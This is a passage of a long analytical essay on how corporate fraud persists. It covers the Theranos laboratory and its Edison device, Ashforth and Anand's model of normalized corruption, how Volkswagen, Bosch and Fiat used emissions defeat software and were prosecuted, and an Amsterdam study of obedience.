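Most of the laboratory's work never involved the Edison. BioSpace gives its volume as about 890,000 tests a year, while Theranos later voided 50,000 to 60,000 Edison results from two years. If both years were equally busy, the Edison's share was at most about

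30,000 / 890,000 ≈ 0.034,

or between 3 and 4 percent. An employee who spent the day at a commercial machine was doing ordinary laboratory work, and had little reason to think about a device that other people ran.

### Proficiency tests and awkward results

Regulations require laboratories to do proficiency testing, in which they analyse samples from an outside organization that compares their results with those of other laboratories. Mark Pandori, one of the laboratory directors, testified that Theranos ran its proficiency samples on commercial machines, although it ran patients' samples on its own devices. An associate could therefore run these tests honestly and get a good score that did not measure the Edison's accuracy. When Pandori compared the two kinds of machine, he found large differences, but he said only an expert would appreciate how large they were, because they "don't look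 large".

Adam Rosendorff, another director, also complained that managers were unwilling to do proper proficiency testing. FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* reports that Theranos responded to press reports by saying that inspectors had made no finding of "cheating" on these tests. The evidence for this practice therefore comes from the directors' testimony.

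The inspectors, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, arrived unannounced in late 2015. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A writer at Westgard, a website on laboratory quality control, called the full findings, more than 121 pages long, "as bad an inspection report as I have ever seen".

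Two months later, CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) rejected the company's reply point by point. One dispute concerned troponin, a protein that doctors measure to help diagnose heart attacks. In a 2014 proficiency test on a Siemens machine, four of Theranos's five troponin results fell outside the range based on all participating laboratories. Theranos had apparently worked out its own range from unrelated data, which can make an outlying result look acceptable without altering it. The company told the agency that it expected no effect on patients.

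Theranos had also proposed a rule for withdrawing Edison results. It would void patients' results from any period in which ten consecutive quality checks had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 30 percent. Under that rule, Theranos could have let results stand even if a sample with a true value of 100 read below 70 or above 130 nearly a third of the time. CMS complained that the company had not explained which periods it examined. That March, Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015.

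CMS also found that the laboratory had no written quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, about eight months after the Walgreens launch. Staff had run checks before then, but Theranos could not show what rules they had followed. The agency faulted the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff, as well as the tests.

These findings gave some support to Holmes, who told Das that the bad results came from poor laboratory work, not the device. Her lawyers argued on appeal that CMS had never determined whether the technology was accurate. The scientists who had developed the device and the laboratory staff could each blame the other group for bad results, but Das had data from both. He told Holmes that the Edison was reporting prostate results for women that "should only be detected in males", and concluded that it was "unsuitable for clinical use".

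### Three directors

By law, the laboratory director is responsible for the accuracy of the results. Rosendorff held the post from April 2013 until November 2014. MassDevice reported that he warned Holmes about accuracy before the launch and also raised problems with training and staffing. He testified that he later felt "pressured to vouch for results" he did not trust.

Holmes's lawyers cross-examined him for more than four days and argued that his incompetence had hidden the laboratory's problems from her. They also pointed to evidence that managers had dealt with the problems he raised, according to Fortune (2021). After the verdict, Holmes claimed that he had come to her house and said that prosecutors "tried to make everyone look bad", Dark Daily reported. The judge held a hearing and refused a new trial.

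His successor, Sunil Dhawan, was Balwani's dermatologist. He visited the laboratory twice and worked for Theranos for about ten hours in total. For about a year, he was legally responsible for patients' results but knew almost nothing about how the laboratory produced them. When Theranos told CMS that he no longer held the post, the agency replied that it would still hold him responsible for every deficiency found in the inspection.

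By the time Das succeeded him and could see the whole record, the laboratory had already stopped using the Edison.

### Promises, agreements and threats

Surekha Gangakhedkar had worked on Theranos's tests for eight years when she came back from holiday in August 2013 and learned that the company was about to use its devices on patients. She told Holmes that they weren't ready. Holmes replied that she had promised the customer and did not have much choice. Gangakhedkar resigned in September, and other scientists also left before the launch. At launch, Theranos had not validated a single test for patients on its own device. Holmes had a countdown to the launch on her office window, much as Boeing's managers had a clock for the MAX.

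Gangakhedkar had signed a non-disclosure agreement but printed emails anyway because she worried that the company would blame her if the launch went wrong, according to MassDevice. She produced them eight years later as a prosecution witness with immunity, so the agreement probably helped keep her knowledge private until then. It would also have discouraged her from warning the people who replaced her.

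Resignations can have the same effect. Gangakhedkar, Cheung and Rosendorff each had a good understanding of what was wrong when they left, and the company replaced Rosendorff with a man who was rarely there. Those who stayed had fewer colleagues to compare notes with.

The legal threats came later, after Holmes and Balwani learned in spring 2015 that John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* was investigating Theranos. They worked out that his sources included Tyler Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff, and Holmes tried to silence them by threatening to sue. She admitted in court that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it. The threats came too late to explain why anyone ran the Edison in 2013, but they may well have kept other people quiet in 2015.

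On 15 October 2015 the *Journal* published Carreyrou's article, which described the limits of the device and the company's reliance on other manufacturers' machines. Several trial witnesses called it pivotal to their understanding of what the device could do. According to prosecutors, some employees realized only during 2016 that Theranos could not support its claims. These late discoveries are the best evidence that divided knowledge kept people from seeing the fraud.

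### What the verdicts settle

The indictment named only Holmes and Balwani, so neither jury had to decide whether any scientist or technician had done wrong. The judge ordered separate trials after Holmes alleged that Balwani had abused her. Both juries found fraud against investors, but only Balwani's found fraud against patients, perhaps because he had run the laboratory's operations and evidence linked him to sending inaccurate results.

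Holmes's acquittal on the patient charges does not mean that the tests were reliable, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. The judge told her jury that it could not convict her merely because she might have broken laboratory regulations. An associate could likewise break a quality-control rule, or report a wrong result, without meaning to cheat anybody. Balwani's conviction doesn't show that the people who carried out his instructions shared his intention to deceive.

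The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani in February 2025 and later refused to rehear either appeal. It held that parts of the testimony from Das, Rosendorff and Pandori were expert opinion, subject to stricter rules than the trial court applied, but that any error was harmless because all three would have qualified as experts. The court added that Das's opinions probably hadn't affected the verdict, given the other evidence against Holmes. The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, leaving his 155-month sentence in place.

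In March 2026 a judge cut Holmes's sentence from 135 to 123 months under a retroactive rule for people with no criminal record, according to the CNN report in Celebitchy's *Elizabeth Holmes approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027. She has also asked President Trump to release her early (Duffy and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*), and the request was still pending in late September.

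### Different explanations for different staff

The appeals court's ruling on expert testimony helps show what junior staff could have known. The court allowed Cheung's opinion of the Edison because forming it took no special training. It reasoned that if several toasters of one model keep burning the bread, anyone can conclude that the model has a fault. But it treated comparisons with other laboratories as a matter for experts. So an associate straight from college could tell that something was wrong, but would have struggled to judge how serious it was. Divided knowledge and a belief that the faults were early problems that would pass explain much of how such associates behaved, so we need not assume that they calculated or made excuses.

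Normalization of deviance fits the Theranos laboratory staff less well. The engineers Vaughan studied slowly moved away from a standard, but the Edison had no written procedure in its first months, and its checks failed often from the start. A newcomer who had never seen another laboratory might still have taken the failure rate as normal.

Scientists who had spent years on the device knew more. Failed prototypes are normal in research, and some of these scientists may have kept that attitude after the launch, when the failures began to affect patients. Others may have told themselves, as Holmes told Gangakhedkar, that the company had made a promise. This is a guess, because records from those who stayed are lacking. Engaged followership may explain why some of them kept going, and it fits Rosendorff's account of leaving, since he had concluded that managers cared more about publicity and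 fundraising than about patients.

Ignorance of the problems cannot explain why Rosendorff stayed for fourteen months after the launch. If his managers fixed some of them, as the defence maintained, each fix would have given him a reason to stay a little longer, which is close to incremental commitment. In his own testimony, he put more emphasis on pressure.

The evidence that Holmes and Balwani acted deliberately is much stronger. In private messages they called the laboratory a "disaster zone". In 2015 Balwani suggested disclosing that Theranos ran a large conventional laboratory and predicted that the disclosure would "shock people". Holmes still maintains that she did nothing wrong, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Thirsts Over Trump After Shock Release Plan Revealed*.

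The excuse of divided knowledge is weakest for the employees who staged the fake demonstrations, because they could see the whole deception. They may have thought of it as a harmless show for a product that was nearly ready, but some of the visitors were deciding whether to invest.

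## How a corrupt practice becomes routine

The motives of the managers who approved a fraud cannot fully explain why it continues after they leave. Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for most of a decade, during which at least three people in turn headed its engine development. Theranos, by contrast, tested patients' blood on its Edison device for about two years, and the same two people ran the company throughout.

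In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the best-known account of how corruption becomes routine, management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argue that corruption lasts when three processes reinforce one another. In institutionalization, a first corrupt act becomes part of an organization's structures and then a routine. In rationalization, the group develops self-serving reasons why the act is acceptable or even admirable. In socialization, newcomers learn to see it that way too. They define corruption as the misuse of authority for the gain of a person, a unit or a whole organization, so their model covers not only embezzlers but also engineers who cheat for their employer.

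### From one act to a procedure

Commenting on the model in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, Aizawa (2019) notes that the process often begins with leaders. They don't have to do anything corrupt themselves. In a passage on the quotation site organism.earth, Ashforth and Anand write that leaders who reward, condone or ignore corruption often send employees a clear signal. If a corrupt act pays off, people remember it and repeat it. They then build it into the organization's procedures, and eventually staff carry it out without asking whether it is proper.

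In *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas press release about the model, Anand gives the example of an American pharmacy chain. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was wrongly rejecting a tenth of the chain's claims and not correcting its errors. An official at the chain decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The practice continued long after the official had left, and the clerk who entered the duplicates did not know the reason for them.

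Suppose the chain files 1,000 claims of equal value. Medicare pays 900 of them. If it also rejects a tenth of the 100 duplicates, the chain collects

900 + 0.9 × 100 = 990,

which is slightly less than Medicare owes it. The official could sincerely have thought this fair. But if Medicare later fixed its errors, it would pay all 1,100 claims, and the chain would be overcharging by 10 percent although nobody there had decided to.

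### Excuses that belong to the group

People often sense that something is wrong with a corrupt practice even when it is routine, so they need reasons to carry on. *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector*, an interview study that extends the model, describes six of these rationalizations. The table pairs each with the closest of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement.

| Rationalization | What people tell themselves | Closest of Bandura's mechanisms |
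|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I had no choice" | Displacement of responsibility |
| Denial of injury | "No one was harmed" | Distortion of consequences |
| Denial of the victim | "They deserved it" | Attribution of blame |
| Social weighting | "Others are much worse than me" | Advantageous comparison |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "It saved the firm" | Moral justification |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I was just getting even" | None |

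The overlap is unsurprising, because Ashforth and Anand drew on Bandura, on Tenbrunsel and Messick's ethical fading, and on an older theory by the criminologists Sykes and Matza (1957) about how offenders excuse themselves. The main addition is the ledger, where people think of the wrong as settling an account. The pharmacy official reasoned this way, and Revco's executives saw their false claims to Ohio the same way.

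Ashforth and Anand also differ from Bandura in treating excuses as something a group shares. Anand points out that outsiders usually find such excuses transparently self-serving, but they are meant for colleagues and work as long as colleagues accept them. A new employee can therefore adopt an excuse that colleagues already use instead of inventing one.

Probably only some of the people involved in a corrupt practice need excuses, since others act without thinking. Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004), in an article also called *Business as usual*, write that recent corporate frauds had mostly involved the knowing cooperation of many employees, who were otherwise caring parents and gave to charity. Such people need excuses, but the pharmacy's clerk did not, because she didn't know what she was doing. Anand and Ashforth hold that all three processes must be present for corruption to become a lasting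 group practice. The clerk's case suggests that this is too strong, at least for the junior staff of a large organization, where the division of work can lead people to take part without excuses or persuasion.

### How newcomers learn to go along

Ashforth and Anand describe three ways in which groups draw newcomers into corruption. In co-optation, rewards lead newcomers to think better of the practice. A salesperson whose bonus depends on padded orders may soon find reasons to defend them. In incrementalism, the group leads newcomers through incremental commitment, from minor acts to serious ones. In compromise, people become involved in corruption while trying in good faith to solve a pressing problem, as when an engineer signs one doubtful report to save a colleague's project.

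These methods work best inside what Ashforth and Anand call a "social cocoon", a group whose members hear little from anyone who would question the practice. Veterans act as if it were acceptable and attribute a newcomer's doubts to naivety. They may praise the corrupt behaviour as "aggressive" or "loyal". If people still refuse, the group first makes pointed remarks to bring them round, and later insults or ostracises them to make them leave. Some groups avoid this resistance by hiring friends, relatives or people who learned similar habits at other firms.

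### Why replacing people may not be enough

Each process makes the others easier. A routine gives newcomers a task that already looks official, and the group's excuses settle their doubts about it. Once they accept the excuses, they become veterans, which keeps the routine going and makes the excuses more credible to the next recruits. Ashforth and Anand write that "an organization is corrupt today because it was corrupt yesterday." If a company dismisses the instigators but keeps everything else, their successors inherit the procedure and the excuses for it.

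They conclude that a company has to change its systems as well as its staff, and that preventing corruption works better than correcting it afterward. According to the University of Arkansas, they recommend ethics audits, confidential advice for employees, an independent ombudsman, and judging people by their methods as well as their results. Misangyi, Weaver and Elms (2008) similarly argue that efforts to end corruption through incentives and formal rules have had limited success because they neglect the norms and ways of thinking that sustain it.

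But a corrupt practice can also survive a change of staff because it is still profitable. A new manager with the same targets and the same small chance of getting caught may make the same calculation as the old one. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only when the practice is no longer worth the risk. If the pharmacy's clerk kept entering duplicates after that point, that would be routine, whereas stopping would look more like calculation.

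### Volkswagen's software passes to new hands

Volkswagen's test-detection software is a good example of institutionalization. Engineers took it over from Audi in 2006, so it had already been used before it went into Volkswagen's new American diesel, the EA 189. When the EA 288 replaced that engine for the 2015 model year, the cheating continued. Nobody had to propose keeping the software, because software stays in a product line unless somebody takes it out.

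Yet the practice was not fully routine, because people with the power to stop it kept having to make decisions about it. Three heads of engine development in turn approved the software or an addition to it.

There is also little sign of gradual socialization, at least at the top. The third head had been at Volkswagen for only nine months when engineers told him about the software. He faced an urgent problem that he had not caused, which sounds like compromise, but his order to destroy their document suggests that he joined the scheme knowingly. Some of those involved below him were not newcomers. James Liang, who had helped to plan the software in 2006, still worked for the company when the scandal broke.

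The evidence on rationalization is even weaker. Volkswagen admitted that its staff told regulators many lies, but its admissions include almost nothing about how staff justified those lies to one another. This absence proves little, because a negotiated confession is unlikely to include such justifications.

The case therefore supports Ashforth and Anand on one important point, that changing the managers did not end the cheating. It does not show that routine was the reason. Cheating was still profitable and the consequences of confessing kept getting worse, so a new manager who simply weighed the gains against the risks would also have kept going. The model may better fit the programmers who maintained the code, but the public record contains very little about them.

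### Corrupt companies and corrupt employees

Ashforth and Anand's broad definition covers two different problems. Pinto, Leana and Pil (2008), in *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?*, separate them by who benefits and whether people act together. In a "corrupt organization", a group acts together for the organization's benefit, usually under the direction of senior people. In an "organization of corrupt individuals", many members act corruptly for their own benefit and need not cooperate, as in a police department where bribe-taking has spread from officer to officer.

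An organization becomes an "organization of corrupt individuals" gradually. Pinto and colleagues set no fixed threshold but suggest three signs that this has happened. It is hard to say which parts are corrupt, there are too many culprits to dismiss at once, and the problem would probably return even if they were all dismissed. An organization counts as a "corrupt organization" if even one group breaks the law on its behalf, so Volkswagen was one no matter how many of its employees were honest.

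The distinction affects how a company can control either kind of corruption. Pinto and colleagues warn that attempts to control one kind may unwittingly create the other. A company can be strict about expense claims and still lie to a regulator. Anand complains that some executives write ethics codes to stop employees from cheating the company but not from cheating on its behalf.

### Staff who enjoy lying

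*Trusted to Deceive* (Jenkins and Delbridge, 2016) adapted the model to a company that did nothing illegal. VoiceTel, a pseudonym, answers phones for other British firms, and its receptionists pretend to be in those firms' offices. A receptionist might tell a caller that the person they wanted had gone to make a cup of tea. Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 66 of the staff, and 30 of the 48 receptionists among them talked about lying as part of the job.

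Most employees found lying strange and demanding at first. The owners treated staff generously and trusted them to decide how far to go for each client, without scripting the lies or timing the calls. They recruited mainly through employees' friends and families, paid a £250 bonus for a recommendation, and asked receptionists which candidates would fit in. The receptionists justified the lies as harmless acts of loyalty to clients. With practice, they came to enjoy lying and take pride in doing it well.

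Ashforth and Anand mostly describe groups that put pressure on newcomers. At VoiceTel, employees strengthened the practice themselves, in return for kindness and trust. Good treatment can apparently also produce willing participants, who may be harder to recognize because they are happy.

The study is a limited test of the model. VoiceTel had deceived callers since its founding, so the study can't show how an honest company becomes dishonest. Few callers lost anything by believing that the receptionist was on site, and staff might have refused to tell lies that hurt someone. Jenkins and Delbridge set out to study call-centre work in general and learned of the lying during their interviews, so they relied on staff's memories of their early discomfort.

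### Colleagues who put up with it

The model assumes that corrupt groups need secrecy, but in some places everybody knows about the corruption. For *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector*, researchers interviewed 58 managers from Greek public bodies and the private firms that dealt with them. Most said they were bystanders, and they described corruption as an everyday fact that they disapproved of and wanted to end.

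On this account, the bystanders had come to see tolerating corruption as normal, although they didn't think corruption itself was right. The researchers call this "second-order normalization". The concept matters because the original model barely covers people who neither join in nor stop what they see. Volkswagen's objectors in 2006 and 2012 may have been in that position if they stayed and kept quiet after their superiors overruled them.

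The managers all attended evening classes at one business school, and the researchers interviewed only people who said they had seen corruption. Some may have called themselves bystanders to hide their own involvement. The Greek findings are also hard to apply to a company that is deceiving a regulator. Greek officials could continue even though the public knew, whereas Volkswagen's scheme ended within weeks of an employee's disclosure to California. Tolerance among colleagues might explain why nobody inside stopped the cheating, but the company still needed to keep outsiders from finding out.

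### How the model differs from Vaughan's

Ashforth and Anand's account resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, and writers sometimes use the two interchangeably. In both, a decision that people first had to justify is later accepted as precedent. But in Ashforth and Anand's model the first act is already corrupt, and somebody usually has reason to know it, whereas Vaughan's engineers began with a sincere technical judgment.

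This is why excuses are central to the account of corruption but barely appear in Vaughan's. The organizational barriers she describes also hid the danger mostly by accident, whereas a corrupt group has a reason to hide what it does.

The difference is hardest for junior employees to see. In either organization, a new employee finds a procedure that has been approved in the past and colleagues who think it is ordinary. The pharmacy's clerk could not have known which kind of organization she had joined without finding out how the procedure began.

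### How far researchers have tested it

Ashforth and Anand built their model largely from published cases at large American companies, and later researchers have mostly applied it to more cases. In their review *Corporate Corruption*, Castro, Phillips and Ansari found 1,693 management articles that mentioned corruption but called research on companies fragmented. They identify four approaches, which treat corruption as rational action, institutionalized practice, cultural norm or moral failure, and say that scholars who take different approaches have seldom engaged with one another. As a result, few studies have directly compared Ashforth and Anand's explanation with the view that corruption is a rational choice.

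Researchers have tested rationalization most, through the studies of moral disengagement. Institutionalization is much harder to test because someone would have to follow a practice through several generations of staff while it was still secret. To check whether all three processes are necessary, researchers would need to find organizations that lacked one of them and see whether the corruption died out. Neither the VoiceTel study nor the Greek one did this. People also rarely notice corrupt practices that end when their instigator leaves, so the known cases probably make corruption look more durable than it usually is.

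## How emissions cheating spread among suppliers and carmakers

Ashforth and Anand explain how a corrupt practice survives inside one organization, but Volkswagen's test-detection software passed between companies. Volkswagen's American diesel got it from Audi, and the code came from Bosch, a German parts maker that also supplied Volkswagen's competitors.

When several companies cheat in similar ways, the practice may have spread between them, or each may have found the same way around the same problem. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that recirculating exhaust gas through a diesel engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. Every diesel maker faced this trade-off and knew in advance how regulators would drive the car in the test. Similar software at two carmakers is therefore weak evidence of contact between them, unless the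 same people worked for both.

### One supplier, two carmakers

Contag and fellow computer scientists studied the software in a Bosch engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust cleaning. Every car in the Volkswagen scandal had this unit, and so did the Fiat 500X. Bosch wrote the code, and each carmaker then set the values Bosch had left open, such as temperature limits. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code.

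Bosch's documents call the Volkswagen function the "customer-specific acoustic condition". When the engine started within certain temperature limits, the software put the car in its clean mode and kept it there until it ruled out a test. Early versions did so after too much time or too many engine revolutions. From about May 2007, six months after Volkswagen's head of engine development ordered the project to continue, Bosch's code also compared the distance the car had covered with the time it had taken. Each pair of curves in the code set the least and the most distance a car could have travelled by each moment of a particular test. If the car strayed outside every pair, the software concluded that it was not being tested. The number of pairs rose from none to seven, and then to ten in the software for a Volkswagen Passat released in December 2014. One pair closely followed the American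 city test.

Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X changed its emissions controls according to a timer. The car's catalyst stored nitrogen oxides and had to burn them off regularly, which used extra fuel. Bosch's documents describe two sets of rules for when to do so, one labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules applied only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, long enough to cover the European test, which lasts about 20 minutes. A week before a German environmental group accused the 500X of exceeding emissions limits, Fiat Chrysler had stated publicly that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared.

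Bosch gave Volkswagen and Fiat different functions, so Fiat did not simply copy Volkswagen. If Bosch's staff passed anything on, it was probably a willingness to write one set of rules for the test and another for the road.

The researchers also built a program to search for the Volkswagen function automatically. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software files, or

406 / 926 ≈ 44 percent.

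That figure doesn't show how many of the world's diesels cheated. Most of the files came from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, many were successive versions of the same software, and the program would have missed a simple timer like Fiat's. The technical documents came from websites for car enthusiasts, so their authenticity isn't certain, although the researchers checked important parts against the software.

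### The supplier's defence

A supplier in Bosch's position can argue, with some justification, that it provides a function and the customer decides how to use it. Volkswagen and Fiat chose the numbers, and the Fiat function included switches that could turn off the double set of rules. The work was also finely divided. One Bosch document for Volkswagen ran to 8,771 pages and the one for Fiat to 12,547, so a programmer could have written many functions without learning what any customer did with them.

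The defence is most plausible for the early acoustic function, because a timer that changes fuel injection shortly after the engine starts could be there to reduce noise. It is weak for the curves, because how far a car has travelled in a given time has nothing to do with how noisy its engine is. Engineers working on test stands would not have needed the curves either, since they would know when they were running a test and could flip a switch. The word "homologation" in the Fiat documents is just as hard to reconcile with the defence, although it is not evidence of who asked for the function.

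Bosch may also have known how Volkswagen meant to use its software. In September 2015 the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that Bosch had warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using the function in cars on the road would be illegal. American car owners later alleged in a lawsuit that Bosch had asked Volkswagen in 2008 to cover any liability arising from it. Bosch kept supplying the software, so if these accounts are right, its warning protected the company more than the public.

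Bosch called the owners' claim that its employees had conspired with Volkswagen "wild and unfounded", and declined to comment on the firmware study because of pending legal matters, according to the research service BNEF. It settled with the owners in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff, which the company accepted. Prosecutors in Hanover fined Continental, another maker of engine control units, €100 million on similar grounds in 2024. Negligent supervision is a much milder finding than fraud, and it leaves open what the programmers knew.

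In December 2018 IAV, a Berlin engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy and pay a $35 million fine. It admitted that its employees had helped design and install Volkswagen's cheating software, and that a manager who knew the software's purpose had told them to continue. A firm that depends on one customer for work and is partly owned by it is in a poor position to object.

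People on both sides of such a contract can shift responsibility to the other side. The supplier's engineer can say that the customer chose the settings, and the customer's engineer can say that a respected supplier sold the function as a standard product. Both are partly right, and neither has to ask what the finished car does.

### Who admitted what

Outside the Volkswagen group, two companies have pleaded guilty in American emissions cases, and two others have paid large sums to end theirs without admitting wrongdoing.

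| Company | Conduct | Outcome | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler's American company | Misled regulators and buyers about the emission controls on more than 100,000 Jeep and Ram diesels | Pleaded guilty in 2022 and paid about $300 million | Yes |
| Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary | Altered or invented test data to get engines approved | Pleaded guilty in 2025 in a settlement worth more than $1.6 billion | Yes |
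| Daimler, maker of Mercedes-Benz | Allegedly fitted defeat devices to about 250,000 diesels | Settled in 2020 for about $1.5 billion | No |
| Cummins, an engine maker | Allegedly fitted defeat devices to about 630,000 engines for Ram pickups | Agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, announced in 2023 | No |

A settlement without admission is weak evidence about what anyone intended, because a company may pay to avoid years of litigation. Fiat Chrysler settled civil claims over the same diesels in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, but its American company pleaded guilty three years later. Hino's case is of a different kind because its engineers falsified the results and needed no software to detect a test, so a shared supplier can't explain what they did.

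Carmakers were also cheating on emissions long before Volkswagen's American diesel scandal. Contag and colleagues recount that between 1991 and 1995 General Motors used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs to tell a test from ordinary driving, because regulators then tested cars with it switched off. When a driver turned the air conditioning on, the engine received extra fuel to prevent stalling, which pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

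In October 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Volvo and Cummins, settled a much bigger American case without admitting wrongdoing. The government alleged that their software had changed the injection timing on about 1.3 million engines during motorway driving, which saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxides. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or

$83.4 million / 1.3 million ≈ $64

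per engine. The companies also committed themselves to spending far more on cleaner engines, so $64 understates what the case cost them. Even so, it was a small penalty per engine, and Cummins was in trouble again 25 years later.

These cases should have warned carmakers. Any company designing a diesel for American buyers in 2006 could have learned that regulators treated such software as illegal. The engineer who called Volkswagen's function "cycle-beating" that May was using a blunt, established trade term, so this kind of cheating was already familiar in the industry.

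### When the rule itself is unclear

European rules define a defeat device much as American ones do, so whether a system qualifies as one depends largely on what counts as "normal" driving. Carmakers can disagree about that in good faith, and the largest test of the disagreement has been in England.

About 1.6 million people have brought claims against many manufacturers in the English High Court. They alleged that almost every diesel built under the European standards in force from roughly 2009 to 2016 contained a prohibited defeat device, according to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026). The judge, Lady Justice Cockerill, examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, and rejected most of the allegations on 10 July 2026. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026),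 explains that she counted something as a defeat device only if it detected the emissions test and was intended to make the car's emissions controls work differently during it. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides agreed that these cars had to meet the test's limits only during the test.

Cockerill found against the makers over two devices. Another judge, Constable (2026), describes them in a later ruling, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*. One, in a Mercedes, controlled the engine's coolant temperature and ran on a timer that, much like Fiat's, lasted slightly longer than the European test. Mercedes removed it in an update in December 2015, three months after the Volkswagen scandal broke. The other, in two Peugeot-Citroën models, split the fuel injection in two under conditions that matched the most demanding part of the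 test. In road tests it ran for only one second. Cockerill found that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still held that it recognized the test.

Audi's acoustic function also began as a way to make a diesel quieter. An engineer can start with a real technical aim and end up with software that runs almost only during the emissions test. This path looks more like drift than anything Volkswagen decided in 2006. A court can call the software a defeat device without deciding what the engineer thought.

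Cockerill also worked out what she would have decided under a broader definition. By Constable's count, it would have made half of the disputed devices in the Renault and Nissan cars illegal, along with half of those in the Peugeot-Citroën cars and one of ten in the Mercedes cars. The claimants calculated that this would have covered 12 of the 20 vehicles. Even then, she limited normal driving to temperatures between 3°C and 30°C, among other conditions, so a carmaker could weaken the controls on a frosty morning without breaking the rule.

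Much of this remains in dispute. Mercedes disagreed with the finding against it, and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, maintained that all its vehicles comply with the rules, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). The claimants argue that Cockerill's definition is too narrow and conflicts with rulings of the European Union's highest court. They say England may now permit devices that are illegal across much of Europe, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026). On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused them permission to appeal and told them to apply directly to the Court of Appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Constable had meanwhile let a trial on damages go ahead against Mercedes alone. Mercedes says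 buyers suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

### Agreeing not to do better

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for running a cartel with Daimler. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly to discuss AdBlue, the exhaust-cleaning fluid. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. All three companies admitted taking part, and Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

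The Commission did not find that the carmakers had agreed to use defeat devices, or that BMW had cheated in any test. But the agreement affected what engineers could reasonably ask for. If a rival had been selling diesels with large tanks, an Audi engineer could have pointed to them when arguing against cutting the dose to save space. The cartel made such an example less likely, so a small tank could seem like an unavoidable part of car design.

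### What engineers took to be normal

An engineer who doubts a practice can compare it with what other companies do, by asking a supplier, remembering a previous employer or taking a rival's car apart. If they all do the same thing, the comparison reassures the engineer. Staff who change jobs could also spread a practice by bringing along their sense of what is acceptable. The guilty pleas contain little evidence that this happened between competitors, and little about what engineers believed their rivals were doing.

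The belief that everyone cheats can also support a calculated decision to cheat. If competitors have sold similar cars for years without being caught, the risk looks small, and an honest company whose diesel is more expensive or uses more fuel will lose customers to them. So evidence that cheating was common, even where engineers knew it, isn't enough to tell normalization from calculation.

The kind of software is a better guide to what engineers believed. Engineers who built emissions controls that weakened in cold weather could see similar designs at other companies and point to an unclear rule, and an English judge has since agreed with many of them. It is easy to believe that they honestly thought this was normal. Software that detected when a car was being tested was illegal even under the narrowest definition of a defeat device that a court has adopted, and the American cases of the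 1990s had made the risk public. Engineers who built it may have thought it was common, but they had much less reason to think it was allowed.

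## Why some employees resisted

An experiment in Amsterdam suggests that many people who read about Volkswagen or Theranos would have taken part in the wrongdoing, although most assume they would have refused. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compares what 138 students said they would do, based on a description of the experiment, with what 149 other students did when they took part.

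A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each participant to name a few fellow students. He explained that he had recently cut six people in Rome off from all sight and sound, that all of them had panicked, and that he had carried on when two asked to stop. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the participant to write a message persuading the students they had named to join. The message had to include words such as "exciting" and "superb" and could not mention the harm. The experimenter then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to the university's ethics committee.

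| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions about themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Students' predictions about the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Refusing should have been easy, because participants could stop without penalty, they made the decision alone, and the people at risk were their friends. The experimenter made a single request, so a series of small steps cannot explain why they agreed. But some of them may have had a fairly innocent reason. They knew the ethics committee had not yet approved the research, so they could assume it would block anything dangerous.

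Obedience also varies a lot between experiments. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) found that only 30 percent of participants followed every order to make increasingly hostile remarks to another person. Those participants insulted somebody directly. Most corporate wrongdoing is more like the Amsterdam experiment, in which students wrote a message to people who were not there.

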